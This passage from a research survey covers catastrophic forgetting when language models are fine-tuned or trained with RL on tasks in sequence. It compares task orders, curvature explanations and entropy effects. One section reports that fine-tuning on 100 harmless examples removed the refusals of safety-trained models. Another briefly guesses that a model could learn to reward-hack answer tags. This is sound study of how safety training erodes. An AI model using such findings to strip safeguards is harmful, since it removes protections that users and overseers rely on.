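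Some of that early benefit may have little to do with mathematics. The team capped answers at 16,384 tokens, so if the starting model often ran past the cap on competition problems, any training that taught it to finish sooner would raise its score. This explanation is a conjecture, though it would fit the 16.4-point gain in mathematics from code training.

Ding and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small Microsoft model. Mathematics training raised the mathematics score from 40.15 to 48.14, and question-answering training then lowered it to 47.56. The paper describes this drop as smaller but in the same direction. The team ran each experiment only once, so a loss of 0.6 points is too small to count as a replication, and one of the five competition sets rose slightly. The Phi result does support the idea that a long question-answering stage need not do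 much harm. The team advises caution about small differences, which applies to most of the numbers above except the 8.8-point fall.

### The same order on a different model

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same four tasks in the same order. Its mathematics score ended at 60.4, against 56.9 for a copy trained only on mathematics and 55.5 for the starting model. Mathematics therefore finished 3.5 points above its single-task score, whereas it finished 9.2 points below in the other team's experiment, even though the two teams used similar data (both drew their mathematics problems from OpenR1-Math and their questions from SuperGPQA).

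The claim that writing is fragile also comes from the *Omni-Thinker* paper. In its July 2025 version, Li and colleagues call creative writing the most vulnerable of the four tasks, with an average change of −4.57%, and coding the most resilient, at +1.06%. Both figures are averages over copies of the model that each trained on one other task, so they measure negative transfer. The team's later results from training in sequence suggest a different conclusion.

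| Order | Question answering | Code | Writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 41.5 | 29.6 | 74.2 |
| Each task alone | 51.3 | 36.1 | 78.3 |
| Code, mathematics, question answering, writing | 52.2 | 35.4 | 84.2 |
| Question answering, mathematics, code, writing | 39.0 | 31.6 | 79 |
| Question answering, writing, code, mathematics | 36.3 | 31.9 | 82 |

Writing ended at or above its single-task score in all three sequences. Given the 2-point spread in the writing scores, 79 is no different from 78.3, but 84.2 is probably a real gain. Question answering came before writing in each sequence. Training on question answering alone had cut the writing score to 63.0, but the later writing stage repaired any such harm.

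In the last sequence, the model was trained on code and mathematics after writing, and it still scored 82 on writing. The matrix had forecast 73.1, about 9 points too low for the task that the method treats as fragile. Li and colleagues attribute the error to how training on checkable tasks changes the randomness of a model's output, which a later section discusses.

Tasks with checkable answers did worse. Question answering ended at 39.0 and 36.3 in the two orders that trained it first. That training had raised its score by 9.8 points, but the later stages brought it below the untrained model's score. It kept its gain only when writing was the one task trained after it.

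Code ended 4 to 5 points below its single-task score in the two sequences where it came third, and close to that score when it came first. Question answering and whatever else preceded code may have made the model less able to learn it (rigidity), or the task that followed may have caused forgetting. Scores measured between stages would show which explanation is right. The matrix rates code as resilient, and its forecasts of 36.7 and 33.9 were too high compared with the measured scores of 31.6 and 31.9.

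The most direct test of writing is to train it first and question answering immediately afterwards, which none of these sequences do. Li and colleagues ran that test in a fourth order, with writing followed by question answering, mathematics and code. The writing score forecast from the matrix was 62.1, far below the untrained model's 74.2. They report that reversing the recommended order significantly harms performance and that question answering did worse than its forecast of 38.4, so at least part of the harm fell on a task with checkable answers.

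### The losses side by side

The table below lists the forgetting figures in order of size. "Before" is the model's score on a task after training on that task. *Omni-Thinker* does not report scores between stages, so its "Before" score is that of a copy trained on that task alone. The Nemotron-Cascade row is the IFEval result from the first section.

| Model | Order | Earlier task | Before | At the end | Change |
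|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat, instructions | Mathematics | 61.3 | 0.9 | −60.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat, mathematics | Chat | 29.2 | −0.1 | −29.3 |
| Nemotron-Cascade | Supervised stage, preferences | Instruction following | 66.3 | 45.5 | −20.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Chat, mathematics, instructions | Chat | 47.9 | 31.5 | −16.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Question answering, writing, code, mathematics | Question answering | 51.3 | 36.3 | −15.0 |
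| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Question answering, mathematics, code, writing | Question answering | 51.3 | 39.0 | −12.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Code, mathematics, question answering, writing | Mathematics | 66.5 | 57.7 | −8.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Chat, mathematics | Chat | 47.9 | 41.0 | −6.9 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Code, mathematics, question answering, writing | Code | 52.7 | 50.5 | −2.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | Mathematics, chat | Mathematics | 61.3 | 60.0 | −1.3 |
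| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Mathematics, question answering | Mathematics | 48.1 | 47.6 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Code, mathematics, question answering, writing, mathematics again | Writing | 86.5 | 86.0 | −0.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Question answering, mathematics | Question answering | 63.3 | 63.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | Mathematics, writing | Mathematics | 66.8 | 67.2 | +0.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Question answering, writing, code, mathematics | Writing | 78.3 | 82 | +4 |

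Because the scales differ, the order of neighbouring rows is unreliable, but the broad pattern is fairly clear. Mathematics appears both at the top and near the bottom. Of the seven losses above 8 points, five were on tasks with checkable answers and two were on chat. Chat lost ground in every sequence that put it first, and it lost a great deal on Llama, so the evidence that chat is fragile is stronger than the evidence that open-ended tasks in general are. Code lost little where its forgetting can be isolated, but that is possible for only one model.

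### Why the studies disagree

How a model acquired a skill seems to affect how easily the skill is lost. Cai and colleagues began with base models, which owed their chat skill almost entirely to the chat stage. Qwen's chat score was 3.3 after mathematics training alone and 47.9 after chat training alone. The other two teams began with models that their developer had already trained as assistants and that already wrote fairly well. A few hundred updates may easily undo a skill that a few hundred updates created, but do much less to one built with far more training. Mathematics on Qwen3-4B-Thinking fits this pattern, since it had just gained 23 points. Code does not, because it had gained as much and kept nine tenths of the gain.

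Stage length also varied widely. Cai and colleagues made two passes over each task's data, and Li and colleagues made three. Ding and colleagues trained until scores stopped improving. At 256 prompts per update and 5,120 prompts per task, their 300 updates on question answering amount to 15 passes, and their 600 updates on code amount to 30. A longer later stage usually does more damage. In Cai and colleagues' runs, models trained on chat for four passes lost 3.5 points on chat after two passes of mathematics and 10.4 points after four. Length cannot be the whole explanation, however, because 390 updates of question answering on Phi-4-mini-reasoning did almost no harm.

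Some of the disagreement comes from the tests. Both four-task studies used MMLU-Pro, but the score rose and fell widely in *Omni-Thinker*, while on Qwen3-4B-Thinking it began at 73.96 and stayed between 73.51 and 74.77 throughout the sequence. A model that already answers these questions well gains little from a short course of RL, so it has little to forget. The *Omni-Thinker* version of the test also depends heavily on answer format, as the previous section noted, so its swings may partly reflect how the model states its answers.

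The tests of open-ended ability differ even more across studies. Li and colleagues used 20 MT-Bench conversations, Ding and colleagues used WritingBench, and Cai and colleagues averaged a story-writing test with two general chat tests that include requests for information and code. The largest open-ended losses were on the general chat tests. Creative writing on its own lost 8.0 points on Llama and 1.6 to 11.2 on Qwen, depending on how long the training stages were.

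Similarity between tasks does not predict in any simple way how much training on one will harm the other. Code and mathematics seem close, and on Qwen3-4B-Thinking, training on either one alone raised the score on the other. Question answering and mathematics also seem close, since both reward a correct final answer after a chain of reasoning, but this pair produced the largest loss on that model. Writing is the most distant of the four tasks, yet training on it directly after mathematics did no measurable harm to mathematics. Ding and colleagues attribute these differences to the parts of the network that two tasks share and the direction in which each task changes them.

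## What chains of supervised fine-tuning forget

The long sequences in the previous section all used RL, so they don't show whether the same tasks are fragile under supervised fine-tuning. In *Chained Tuning Leads to Biased Forgetting*, an early and well-controlled study, Ung, Sun and colleagues (2024) compared different orders of supervised fine-tuning. They tested whether later fine-tuning for another purpose makes a model forget its safety training, and whether it forgets the other training as much when safety training comes second.

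### Safety and capability tasks in both orders

The team started from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 rather than the chat version, because the chat version's refusals would have confounded the results. Each stage lasted 100 updates, and they averaged three runs with different random seeds.

Their capability tasks were ARC (school science questions with four options), CommonsenseQA (five options) and CommonsenseQA 2.0 (yes or no). Two of the safety tasks also had fixed answers. ToxiGenQA asks whether a statement about a demographic group is toxic, and BBQ asks questions that invite a stereotype, with "can't answer" among the three options. The last safety task, SaFeRDialogues, trains a model to reply gracefully when someone objects to an offensive remark. The team reported forgetting in points and also relative to the score that the first task, A, had reached:

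relative forgetting of A = points forgotten ÷ accuracy on A after training on A

For example, BBQ accuracy fell from 98.0% after fine-tuning on BBQ to 51.2% after later fine-tuning on CommonsenseQA. Forgetting was 46.9 points, or 48% in relative terms. The table gives forgetting in points for the first task in each sequence.

| Capability task | Safety task | Capability loss when capability came first | Safety loss when safety came first |
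|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | ToxiGenQA | 0.10 | 6.87 |
| ARC | BBQ | 1.02 | 43.45 |
| ARC | SaFeRDialogues | 0.38 | 3.21 |
| CommonsenseQA | ToxiGenQA | −0.05 | 3.98 |
| CommonsenseQA | BBQ | 16.87 | 46.85 |
| CommonsenseQA | SaFeRDialogues | −0.03 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ToxiGenQA | 9.29 | 38.05 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | BBQ | 7.37 | 13.52 |
| CommonsenseQA 2.0 | SaFeRDialogues | −1.00 | 4.36 |

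The safety task lost more than the capability task in all nine pairs, with an average loss of 17.9 points compared with 3.8. In six of the pairs, the capability task lost about a point or less. Rigidity was close to zero, since no task trained second ended more than about 2 points below its score when trained alone.

Guessing on CommonsenseQA 2.0, a capability task, gives about 50% accuracy. Llama 2 reached 61.1% after training on it and fell to 51.8% after further training on ToxiGenQA, losing about 84% of its margin over guessing. ToxiGenQA is also a two-way choice, and when the training order was reversed, Llama 2 lost 92% of its margin on that task. Relative forgetting, which divides the loss by the whole accuracy instead of the margin, is 15% for CommonsenseQA 2.0 and 42% for ToxiGenQA. For this pair, most of the apparent asymmetry comes from Llama 2's small initial margin on CommonsenseQA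 2.0.

SaFeRDialogues is the exception among the safety tasks, with losses between 0.8 and 4.4 points. It is also the only task in the experiment with free-form answers, but its small losses are weak evidence that open-ended tasks resist forgetting, because the test could hardly have shown a large loss. A classifier checked only whether each reply was toxic, and the model scored 95.4% even after training at a tenth of the usual learning rate, compared with 97.5% at the usual rate. On ToxiGenQA, the model scored only 73.4% at the low rate, compared with 89.9% at the usual one.

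Forgetting was also uneven within tasks. The team subtracted the overall drop in performance on a safety task from the drop for each demographic group, and called the difference biased forgetting. It reached 10.1 points when the model was trained on CommonsenseQA 2.0 after ToxiGenQA. Accuracy on statements about Muslims fell the most after each of the three capability tasks.

### Sharp and wide minima

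Ung and colleagues suspected that some tasks end training in a more precarious place. Training on task A should stop near a minimum of A's loss. If the loss climbs steeply around that point, the minimum is sharp, and a small change in the weights does a lot of harm. Near the minimum,

rise in A's loss ≈ ½ × ΔᵀHΔ ≤ ½ × ρ × ‖Δ‖²

Here Δ is the change in the weights during the second task, H is the matrix of second derivatives of A's loss (the Hessian), and ρ is the largest eigenvalue of H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most. The bound is proportional to ρ and to the square of the length of Δ.

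To test the idea, the team estimated ρ from 50 training examples after each first task and compared it with the average forgetting that followed. BBQ and ToxiGenQA had much sharper minima than the capability tasks, but SaFeRDialogues did not. In a linear regression, curvature accounted for 85% of the variation in forgetting.

The correlation is strong but rests on only six tasks. Curvature also cannot explain why BBQ lost 47 points after training on CommonsenseQA but only 14 after CommonsenseQA 2.0, because BBQ's minimum was the same in both cases. The researchers tried to change the curvature by raising the learning rate on the first task, which earlier work had linked to wider minima. This reduced forgetting on BBQ and SaFeRDialogues but increased it on ToxiGenQA, perhaps because the model had learned too little of that task at the lowest rate.

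Two later papers examine this explanation and don't quite agree. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tries to explain why training on an unrelated task affects the steep directions at all, since a random update to a model with billions of weights would almost entirely miss any small set of directions. Its theorem has three conditions: safety depends on a few steep directions, the first updates on the new task avoid them, and the curvature of the new task's loss then bends the path toward them. Drift into the steep directions grows with the square of training time, and the damage grows with the square of the drift. Early in training, the damage therefore grows at least as the fourth power of time, so training twice as long can do sixteen times the harm. The main proof assumes that the model starts out perfectly trained for safety, which no real model is.

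Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, confirm the asymmetry on newer models and revise the explanation. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B extra safety training until the models refused every harmful request in a test set. They then fine-tuned both on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset. After this, Llama complied with 86% of the harmful requests and Qwen with 72%. Scores on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, fell much less, from 66.5 to 52.5 for Llama and from 74.0 to 70.9 for Qwen.

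Guo and colleagues found that safety training had reduced the safety task's curvature roughly a hundredfold across most layers, so refusals did not start out in an especially sharp minimum, at least compared with the model before safety training. Fine-tuning on the 100 harmless examples then raised the curvature again, but only near the output. In the last layer it rose elevenfold for safety and 1.2-fold for a set of science questions. Safety was also more concentrated, with about 49% of the measured curvature in each block's steepest direction, compared with 27% for the science questions. On this account, refusals are vulnerable because they pass through a narrow route in the final layers that ordinary training disturbs. These measurements do not refute the older ones, which compared safety tasks with capability tasks rather than the same task before and after safety training.

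Knowledge losses are mild only when training is short. After 5,000 Alpaca examples, Llama scored 30.6 on MMLU, where random guessing scores 25.

### Which single answers flip

An average score can hide a good deal of forgetting. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly both before and after training may still have gone from right to wrong on 120 of them, if it also went from wrong to right on 120 others. Harmon and colleagues therefore count the two kinds of change separately, arguing that knowing one American president does not make up for forgetting another.

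On multiple-choice tests some flips are only luck, because a model may guess right the first time and wrong the second. If there are k options, the team estimates the share of such flips as

lucky losses = (1 − accuracy before) ÷ (k − 1) × (1 − accuracy after)

With four options and 70% accuracy both times, this is 0.3 ÷ 3 × 0.3, or 3%. About 30 of the 120 losses would be luck, leaving 90. In the paper's example, accuracy falls from 80% to 70% and 10% of answers are lost. The paper gives a corrected figure of about 6%, but the formula gives 8%. The correction assumes that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the options. The team also sampled answers with some randomness, so a half-known answer could flip between two tests of the same model.

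The results differ by stage of training:

| Training stage | Examples | Questions lost | Questions gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Further pretraining on one domain | Qwen2.5-Coder, Qwen2.5-Math | Some in every category, most in the mathematics models | Few |
| Instruction tuning of a base model | Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 | Mainly culture and factual knowledge | Mathematics |
| Reasoning training of a base model | QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 distillations | Culture most, then factual knowledge | Many in mathematics and logic |
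| Reasoning training of an assistant on little data | s1.1, LIMO | Few | Few |
| Reasoning training of an assistant on much data | OpenCodeReasoner, OpenThinker | Many after training on code, fewer after mixed data | Few after code, more after mixed data |

The division into structured and open-ended tasks does not predict these losses, because questions about culture and facts have checkable answers. A better guess is that models lose what the new data leave out, since the broader training mix did less harm. Harmon and colleagues pooled supervised and RL models for the reasoning stages because the two behaved alike, but RL usually does better in the direct comparisons covered in a later section.

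### Lost instruction following

Harmon and colleagues read the wrong answers and found that many were errors of format rather than knowledge. When the options were numbers, some models trained on code gave the number instead of the letter. Others put the answer inside a Python program. A scoring script marks such answers wrong regardless of what the model knows.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Refine Large Language Model Fine-tuning via Instruction Vector*, separated loss of knowledge from loss of the ability to follow instructions. They tested the same facts in two forms. In the knowledge form, the model continues "The capital city of Japan is". In the instruction form, it has to choose the number of the correct city from a list. They fine-tuned the chat version of Llama 2 on six tasks in a row, including summarising, code and arithmetic problems. On general tests outside the sequence,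 accuracy fell by 10.2 points in the instruction form but rose by 1.9 in the knowledge form. The team compared the probabilities of the possible answers instead of reading generated text, so errors in parsing that text cannot explain the drop.

Newer models show the same weakness on a larger scale. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, compared 19 fine-tuned models with the models they came from. Eight mathematics models rose from 11.3 to 56.0 on the 2024 AIME but fell from 71.3 to 52.7 on IFEval, which tests whether models follow explicit constraints. Eight coding models rose from 20.1 to 55.5 on LiveCodeBench but fell from 75.0 to 45.1 on IFEval. The coding models also fell from 95.9 to 62.2 on CoQA, which asks questions about a passage in a conversation.

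Three other models were fine-tuned to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals. The original models recognised messages unrelated to food 98.8% of the time, compared with 22.6% for the fine-tuned ones. In the paper's example, a model assigned a carbohydrate value to "Hello, world!".

These losses are far larger than the low to moderate forgetting that Harmon and colleagues found, largely because IFEval directly tests instruction following, which fine-tuning damages. Most of the 19 models were popular downloads whose training Tang and colleagues did not control, so the results show what happens in practice but not how much training causes such losses. They are also evidence against the claimed asymmetry, because a program can check every constraint in IFEval.

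### Mathematics, science and code in three orders

The most useful figures for structured tasks alone come from *Dynamic Mixture of Latent Memories for Self-Evolving Agents* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposes a method that leaves the original weights frozen and compares it with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The team trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 3,000 examples each of mathematics, multiple-choice science and coding, in three different orders, and tested it on all three subjects after every stage.

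| Order | Stage just finished | Mathematics | Science | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | None | 30.4 | 88.2 | 72.0 |
| Mathematics, science, code | Mathematics | 57.2 | 84.2 | 32.8 |
| | Science | 29.6 | 86.0 | 15.0 |
| | Code | 12.8 | 27.2 | 63.2 |
| Code, science, mathematics | Code | 50.6 | 86.6 | 62.0 |
| | Science | 27.0 | 86.8 | 59.8 |
| | Mathematics | 54.8 | 73.2 | 59.8 |
| Science, code, mathematics | Science | 31.2 | 86.6 | 27.2 |
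| | Code | 20.2 | 62.0 | 59.2 |
| | Mathematics | 54.8 | 73.6 | 59.4 |

Each test had 500 questions, so chance can easily move a score by about 2 points, but not by 40. Mathematics fell from 57.2 to 12.8 when it came first, well below the untrained model's 30.4. Science fell from 86.0 to 27.2 when code followed it in the first order, but only from 86.6 to 62.0 in the third order, where the model had not yet trained on mathematics. As in the RL sequences, how much one task harms another depends on what the model trained on before.

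Two results match those from the four-task RL sequence that Ding and colleagues ran on a related Qwen model. In both experiments, training on question answering right after mathematics did the most damage to mathematics, lowering its score by 6.6 points under RL and 27.6 here. Code lost 2.2 points in both when it was the first task.

The code score held up far less well before the code training stage. Mathematics training alone cut it from 72.0 to 32.8, and science training alone cut it to 27.2. This negative transfer is larger than any in the previous section. Code training recovered most of the loss but never brought the score back to 72.0, and it lowered the score even for a model with no earlier fine-tuning. The programs in the training data may have been no better than those the model already wrote.

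The mathematics scores also changed in ways that are hard to explain as gains and losses of skill. Code training alone raised them by 20 points, and science training then erased the whole gain. As in the RL sequence, training could have raised the score just by shortening the answers, since the team cut them off at 2,048 tokens. The paper doesn't report answer lengths.

### What makes a task fragile

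Answer format explains much of the pattern in the safety experiments. ARC, CommonsenseQA and BBQ all teach the model to name the letter of the best answer, while ToxiGenQA and CommonsenseQA 2.0 both teach it to choose between two labels. Across the twelve sequences without SaFeRDialogues, the first task lost an average of 25.9 points when the next task used the same answer format and 5.3 points when it used a different one. These results from Ung and colleagues' table suggest that a shared format increases forgetting, contrary to their suggestion that it helps a model keep what it learned.

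BBQ shows how this could happen. Half of its training questions lack the information needed to answer them, so the correct choice is "can't answer". Questions in ARC and CommonsenseQA always have a definite answer. A model that learned from them to always pick a definite answer would get every incomplete BBQ question wrong but could still get the rest right, scoring near 50% if the test has the same balance. The BBQ score ended at 54.6% after ARC and 51.2% after CommonsenseQA. If this is right, the model forgot little about stereotypes but lost the habit of declining to answer, because the next task looked the same and rewarded always giving a definite answer.

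Training on a new task can therefore help an earlier one when they share content, as code training did for mathematics, but it seems to do the most harm when the tasks look alike and call for different correct behaviour. Training on a very different task can also cause forgetting. Reynolds (2025), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Mathematical Reasoning Finetuning through Mixed Training*, trained a small model, Flan-T5-Base, on mathematics alone. Its accuracy at judging whether one sentence follows from another fell from 81.0% to 16.5% within the first 1,000 steps. Guessing among that test's three labels would give about 33% accuracy, so the model had probably stopped giving usable labels.

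Forgetting also depends on how shallow the earlier training was. In the six-task sequence of Jiang and colleagues, a newly learned task lost up to 3.0 points at each later stage, while ARC, which was never part of the sequence, lost 0.63. Refusals look shallow too, since Guo and colleagues needed only ten safety examples to restore them after the 100 harmless examples had removed them.

Wang (2025), in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, tries to score how firmly a trained behaviour holds at each token of the output. On a three-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 0.85 at the first token to 0.58 at the fifth and 0.42 at the tenth. If the behaviour does depend mostly on the first few tokens, later training could derail the rest by disturbing only those. This explanation fits refusals, which are usually evident from the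 first few words. The measurements support it less well, because they come from classification tasks whose answers are often only a few tokens long.

The coding results in the three-subject experiment do not fit a simple rule that recently learned skills are lost first. The model's original coding ability collapsed after one stage of mathematics training, but after 3,000 coding examples refreshed it, later stages barely affected it. Those examples did not make the model a better programmer, since its score had dropped by 10 points. They may have fixed the format in which it presents programs, which is most likely what the mathematics and science training had disrupted.

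## Entropy: how training on one task changes the randomness of all outputs

Li and colleagues (*Omni-Thinker*) and Cai and colleagues both attribute the uneven damage in their training sequences to token entropy, the spread of a model's next-token probabilities. On this account, training on one task makes a model more or less random on every task, even when the tasks have no content in common. However, the two teams give opposite advice about training order.

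### Token entropy and temperature

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a score z and converts the scores into probabilities:

p = exp(z ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z ÷ T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting that the person running the model picks, with 1 as the neutral value. The token entropy is

H = −(sum of p × log p over all tokens)

Entropy calculated with natural logarithms is measured in nats. If a vocabulary has only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the entropy is about 0.83 nats. Halving the scores to 1, 0.5 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19 and raises the entropy to about 1.02, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three equally likely tokens. Setting the temperature to 2 would have the same effect. Training that scales a model's scores up or down can therefore make it behave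 as if its temperature had changed.

Researchers usually report the average entropy over all the tokens in a set of answers, which hides how much entropy varies from token to token. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected more than a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote while solving AIME problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, so the model was almost certain what came next. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, about that of a 60/40 choice between two tokens. These high-entropy tokens, which the team calls forking tokens, were often words such as "however", "suppose" and "because", where the reasoning could go in several directions. The low-entropy tokens were mostly word endings and pieces of formulas or code. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) also reports high entropy for words that connect steps of reasoning.

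High-entropy tokens, or forks, matter for learning as well as for generating text. When Wang, Yu and colleagues trained models only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, Qwen3-8B did about as well as it did when trained on all tokens, and two larger models did better. Training only on the other 80% gave much worse results.

### Why reinforcement learning changes entropy

RL with a correctness reward usually lowers entropy. In *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained 11 base models of 0.5 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics and code. Entropy fell towards zero throughout training, and on average 73% of the fall came in the first 200 of 2,400 steps.

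The reason is that an update can either reinforce what the model already favours or promote something it rarely does. For a small update,

change in entropy ≈ −covariance(log p, change in score)

where the covariance is taken over the tokens, each weighted by its probability. In the three-token example, adding 0.5 to the score of the likeliest token lowers the entropy from 0.83 to 0.68, and adding 0.5 to the score of the least likely token raises it to 0.91. Cui and colleagues found that the covariance stayed mostly positive in their runs. In mathematics and code, the tokens that the models already preferred were usually the ones that led to correct answers, so rewarding them made the models more certain.

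Under the same formula, a task can raise entropy if its reward often favours unlikely tokens. In creative writing, a judge that rewards unusual phrasing could have this effect. That would fit the rise in entropy that Li and colleagues and Cai and colleagues observed, but neither team measured the covariance during writing or chat training.

Mathematics training does not have to lower entropy, however. In *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on mathematics. GRPO normally stops pushing a token's probability once it has risen or fallen by 20% in an update. When the team raised the upper limit to 28%, entropy increased during training. The higher limit lets unlikely tokens that led to good answers gain more probability, which raises entropy. The team also trained a model with a bonus that held entropy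 near its starting level, and it ended with a higher AIME score than the model trained without the bonus.

The range of training data also affects entropy. Jin and colleagues' model had an entropy of 0.118 after training on about 17,000 problems and 0.024 after training on 616 similar problems, with about the same average score on the mathematics tests. Two mathematics stages with similar scores could therefore leave a model with very different entropy at the start of the next task. Cui and colleagues fitted the same type of curve relating entropy to accuracy in all their runs, with constants that depend on the model and its training data. They note that other teams saw different patterns and do not call the relationship universal.

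### From one task to every task

Li and colleagues measured how the entropy changes spread. As in their backward transfer matrix, they took a copy of the starting model trained on one task i and tested it on the prompts of each task j:

entropy change (i, j) = (entropy on j after training on i ÷ entropy on j before) − 1

The printed equation has an i where the second j should be, the same error as in the paper's accuracy matrix. Training on mathematics or coding lowered entropy on all four tasks, and training on creative writing raised it. The change depended mainly on the kind of task the copy was trained on, less on the kind it was tested on, and apparently not on how much subject matter the two tasks shared.

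Li and colleagues explain this by proposing that the model learns something like a temperature setting. They point out that a model's mistakes after RL are often illogical but rarely meaningless, and infer that the set of plausible next tokens stays about the same, with only the odds among them changing. Multiplying the weights of the model's last layer by a number below 1 would shrink every score on every task, which would raise entropy without adding new candidates.

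A proof or a program has few points where several continuations are good, so low entropy does little harm and prevents mistakes. A story has many such points, so a model that writes well should need more entropy. Training on structured tasks should therefore be compatible with other structured tasks, while training on writing should disrupt them.

Jin and colleagues found partial independent evidence that the drop in entropy spreads to other tasks. Training on mathematics alone also made their model more certain about the wording of prompts from IFEval, an instruction-following test, though the effect was smaller than on AIME prompts. The evidence is partial because they measured the model's certainty about prompts rather than its answers, and because IFEval does not test creative writing.

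Wang, Yu and colleagues report that after RL on mathematics, about 87% of the positions in the top fifth by entropy in a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model were the same as before training, and entropy changed mostly at these high-entropy positions. This fits the temperature hypothesis, because a change of temperature barely affects the probability of an almost certain token. Many other changes would look similar, though. A direct test would check whether one scaling factor turns the old model's scores into the new model's scores on the same text.

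Li and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such measurement. They also have no experiments showing that forks are more common in open-ended tasks, and they describe their entropy analysis as mostly qualitative. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* does not supply the missing evidence, because its token statistics come only from mathematics problems. Those statistics do show that forks are common in mathematics too.

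### The temperature experiment

To test this explanation, Li and colleagues imitated the effect of an earlier task by changing the temperature at which the model sampled its answers during training. They reasoned that a model trained on writing first would be too random when it reached question answering, so they trained a copy on question answering at a temperature of 1.2 instead of 1.0. A model trained on structured tasks first would be less random when it reached writing, so they trained another copy on writing at 0.1. They tested the copies at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token.

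| Test | Question answering at 1.0 | Question answering at 1.2 | Writing at 1.0 | Writing at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 55.1 | 54.8 | 55.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 30.4 | 26.6 | 30.1 | 27.4 |
| Question answering | 51.4 | 13.9 | 42.0 | 44.9 |
| Writing | 63.0 | 66.7 | 78.3 | 82.5 |

Question answering fell from 51.4 to 13.9 at the higher temperature, and writing rose from 78.3 to 82.5 at the lower one. The team predicted the direction of both changes, and the second brings writing close to the 84.2 it reached with its best training sequence.

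A small rise in temperature can badly damage long answers. Suppose each token in a 1,000-token answer has one right choice with a probability of 99.9% and one wrong choice. The chance of an answer with no errors is about 37%. Raising the temperature from 1 to 1.2 makes the wrong choice about three times as likely at each step and cuts that chance to about 4%. Similarly, when Wang, Yu and colleagues raised the temperature only for low-entropy tokens, their model could start to write nonsense.

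Still, the drop to 13.9 is too large to closely imitate what happens in sequential training. The untrained model scored 41.5, and the lowest question-answering score that Li and colleagues list for a full sequence is 36.3. Something more drastic than a slight increase in randomness must have caused the drop. If nearly all the sampled answers were wrong, rewards would have differed only because of the tags around the answer, and the model could have learned to format the tags correctly around worthless answers. That is a guess, but it would explain why the damage was mostly confined to question answering. The same copy's mathematics score barely changed, which is hard to reconcile with a theory in which randomness spreads to every task.

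The gain in writing may come from matching training to the test rather than from low entropy itself. The test used a temperature of zero, so training at 0.1 gave the model practice at text almost identical to what the judge would later score. Training at 1.0 improved stories that were more random than the tested ones. The gain is about twice the usual spread of the team's writing scores, and each setting has only one result.

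### Entropy and rigidity

Cai and colleagues tracked the average entropy over each batch of training prompts and found that it usually fell during mathematics training and rose during chat training. They also compared the second stage of each sequence with a run that had only that stage. When mathematics came first, entropy on chat prompts was lower than in the chat-only run, and mathematics training began with high entropy when chat came first.

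Low entropy can make a task harder to learn because RL can only reinforce what the model samples. Cai and colleagues sampled eight answers to each prompt. If a better style of reply has a 5% chance of appearing in any one answer, at least one of the eight will show it about 34% of the time. If mathematics training has cut that chance to 1%, the figure falls to about 8%, and on most prompts the judge has no example of the better style to reward. By the same logic, a model that starts mathematics training with high entropy should find more ways to solve a problem.

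The account fits the 9.6-point loss that Cai and colleagues found on chat when Qwen learned mathematics first, but it fits three other results less well. First, creative writing should need more randomness than general chat, but it showed no rigidity in that experiment, and the whole shortfall came from the two general chat tests. Second, Llama did slightly better on chat after mathematics than with chat training alone, although the published entropy curves cover only Qwen, so Llama's entropy may have behaved differently. Third, mathematics after chat scored 0.9 points lower than mathematics alone. Cai and colleagues credit better exploration for the higher mathematics score in the chat-first order, but that score was only 0.4 points above the reverse order's, which is well within noise.

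The training settings are another possible cause of the rigidity. The chat stage included a small penalty for drifting from a reference model, which Cai and colleagues reset at the start of each stage. The penalty therefore kept the model close to the base model in the chat-only run, but close to a version that already had low entropy when chat training followed mathematics. A run without the penalty would show how much of the 9.6 points depends on it.

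### Why entropy does not explain the forgetting of writing

Entropy could plausibly explain harm in the other direction too, when training on writing hurts structured tasks. A model whose outputs have become more random will make more mistakes in long chains of reasoning, at least when its test answers are sampled. Li and colleagues use this to explain why question answering scored lower than they predicted when the model was trained on writing first. But in their single-task runs, training on writing did little harm to mathematics or code, so the effect is probably small unless writing comes immediately before a task that the model has yet to learn.

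Entropy explains why writing held up when training ended with code and mathematics, but it cannot also explain why writing would be easily forgotten. If structured tasks lower entropy and lower entropy raises the writing score, then training on mathematics and code after writing should help writing scores. Li and colleagues say roughly this about that training order, in which writing scored about 9 points above its forecast.

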